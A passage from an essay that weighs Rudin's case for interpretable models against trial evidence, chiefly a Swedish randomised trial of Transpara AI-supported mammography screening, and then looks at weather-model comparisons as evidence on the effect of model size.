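In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that people should make high-stakes decisions with inherently interpretable models, whose form is simple or restricted enough for people to follow. Rudin calls a model a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or is secret because a company owns it.

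Rudin argues that interpretable models can be as accurate as opaque ones, at least when the data consist of meaningful quantities such as age or income. US courts predict reoffending with COMPAS, a program whose workings are secret and which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Rudin's alternative, a list of three rules about age, sex and past offences, is about equally accurate. If clerks make an error in 1% of entries, about 73% of people assessed with 130 entries will have at least one error in their data.

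Rudin argues that adding a separate explanation to a black box does not solve the problem. If the explanation matched the model perfectly, people could use it instead of the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody knows which one. An interpretable model also lets users see which factors it leaves out. COMPAS doesn't use the seriousness of the current crime as an input, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

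The argument is strongest for data of this kind and weaker for medical images. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved accuracy on images, but argues that designers can build some interpretability into image models without losing accuracy. Interpretability may not make a model's confidence more trustworthy, though. The B-cos image classifiers, for example, were interpretable but poorly calibrated.

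One reply is that hospitals can use these systems safely even though nobody understands them. Patients need to know whether a system improves their care, and a trial can measure that without explaining how the system works. Doctors used aspirin for decades before anyone discovered how it relieves pain. On this view, good results in a large trial are a better reason to trust a system than a plausible explanation, which may be false.

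### The Swedish mammography trial

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, provide unusually strong evidence of this kind. Their trial randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden's screening programme to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. Two radiologists read every mammogram in the control group. In the other group, a commercial neural network called Transpara helped decide how many radiologists would read each mammogram.

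The software Transpara gives every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Results from a Swedish model-based analysis of the cost-effectiveness*, Transpara's makers set the scale so that roughly a tenth of examinations receive each score. In the trial, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

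A score of 10 is therefore a rank, not a probability of cancer. In *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues (2026) studied 15,356 women in Germany, using a version that the manufacturer says has the same algorithm. Screening found cancer in about 8% of the women with a score of 10 and about 0.09% of the rest. As with the conjectures, the score is useful because it puts the women most likely to have cancer near the top.

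| Result in the Swedish trial | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

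The trial's main measure was the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, because these include tumours that the screening missed. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The result meets the trial's standard for being no worse, which allowed an increase of up to 20%, but does not establish an improvement.

The published percentages imply that the AI group had about 75 more cancers detected at screening but only about 11 fewer diagnosed between screenings. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. The same may apply to Lehnen and colleagues' results, because all nine invasive cancers that only the software detected were of a type that usually grows slowly.

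The trial supports the reply to Rudin, since women received screening at least as good as before even though nobody could fully explain the network. It doesn't refute Rudin's argument, because it didn't compare the network with an interpretable alternative. At least one radiologist also read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test the software on its own.

Individual failures show why people might still want an explanation. In the German study, 13 of the 115 cancers had scores below 10, and four of these were triple-negative, an aggressive type. One of the four had a score of 2, and only one of the two radiologists who read the mammogram noticed the tumour. Under the Swedish rules, only one radiologist would have read it. The software's training data are secret, and a radiologist cannot tell from a score of 2 what the network overlooked.

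The outcome data partly ease this concern. If the network often missed aggressive tumours, more of them should have appeared between screenings in the AI group than in the control group. Instead, 43 cancers other than the slow-growing type appeared between screenings in the AI group and 59 in the control group, though the trial was not designed to test this difference.

The results are harder to apply to other clinics. Another hospital may have different scanners, less experienced radiologists, or patients with a different risk of cancer. Classifiers of medical images often become less reliable when the scanner changes. A clinic where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram would not save any work by sending low scores to a single reader. Lehnen and colleagues' results suggest that the software can transfer, since it detected 102 of the 115 cancers without any adjustment. But their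 study had no control group, and they used the software as an additional reader, not to reduce the number of radiologists.

Later versions of the software raise a similar problem. The results appeared more than three years after the last woman joined the trial, and a manufacturer can retrain or replace a network in that time. A new version may have a better average score and still miss tumours that the old one detected. People might be able to judge which changes matter if they knew how the network recognised tumours. Without that knowledge, hospitals need to test new versions and keep monitoring them.

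### What these cases can show about size

Organisations that use AI rarely run a smaller version of the same system alongside it, so their results provide little direct evidence about the effect of size. Khaitan and colleagues tested one model, and the Swedish trial compared a network with a second radiologist. The physics-based weather models are not small neural networks, so their results don't show how removing parameters would affect a network.

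Two weather models allow a closer comparison. WeatherNext 2 combines four networks with about 180 million parameters each, while GenCast has 57 million in total. Alet, Price and colleagues, who built WeatherNext 2, found in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025) that its continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), a measure of how well probabilistic forecasts match outcomes, was 6.5% better than GenCast's on average. They also found that its calibration was slightly better in the first week of a forecast.

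Size explains only part of the improvement in CRPS. Alet and colleagues also trained a single network of the same design with GenCast's width, number of layers and time step. It still beat GenCast by 2.7% on average, and by 4% after they trained it on several forecast steps in a row. So the larger size, the use of four networks and the shorter time step together account for roughly the remaining 2.5 percentage points. *FourCastNet 3* (2025), a paper on another AI ensemble, likewise suggests that differences in training probably explain why the ensemble's calibration differs from GenCast's.

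These networks are small compared with leading language models, so the comparison can't show what happens at hundreds of billions of parameters. A weather service could test the effect of size more directly by running a small and a large version from the same starting conditions every day and scoring both. A hospital could run two versions on stored mammograms, but this wouldn't show how radiologists respond to the marks and scores.
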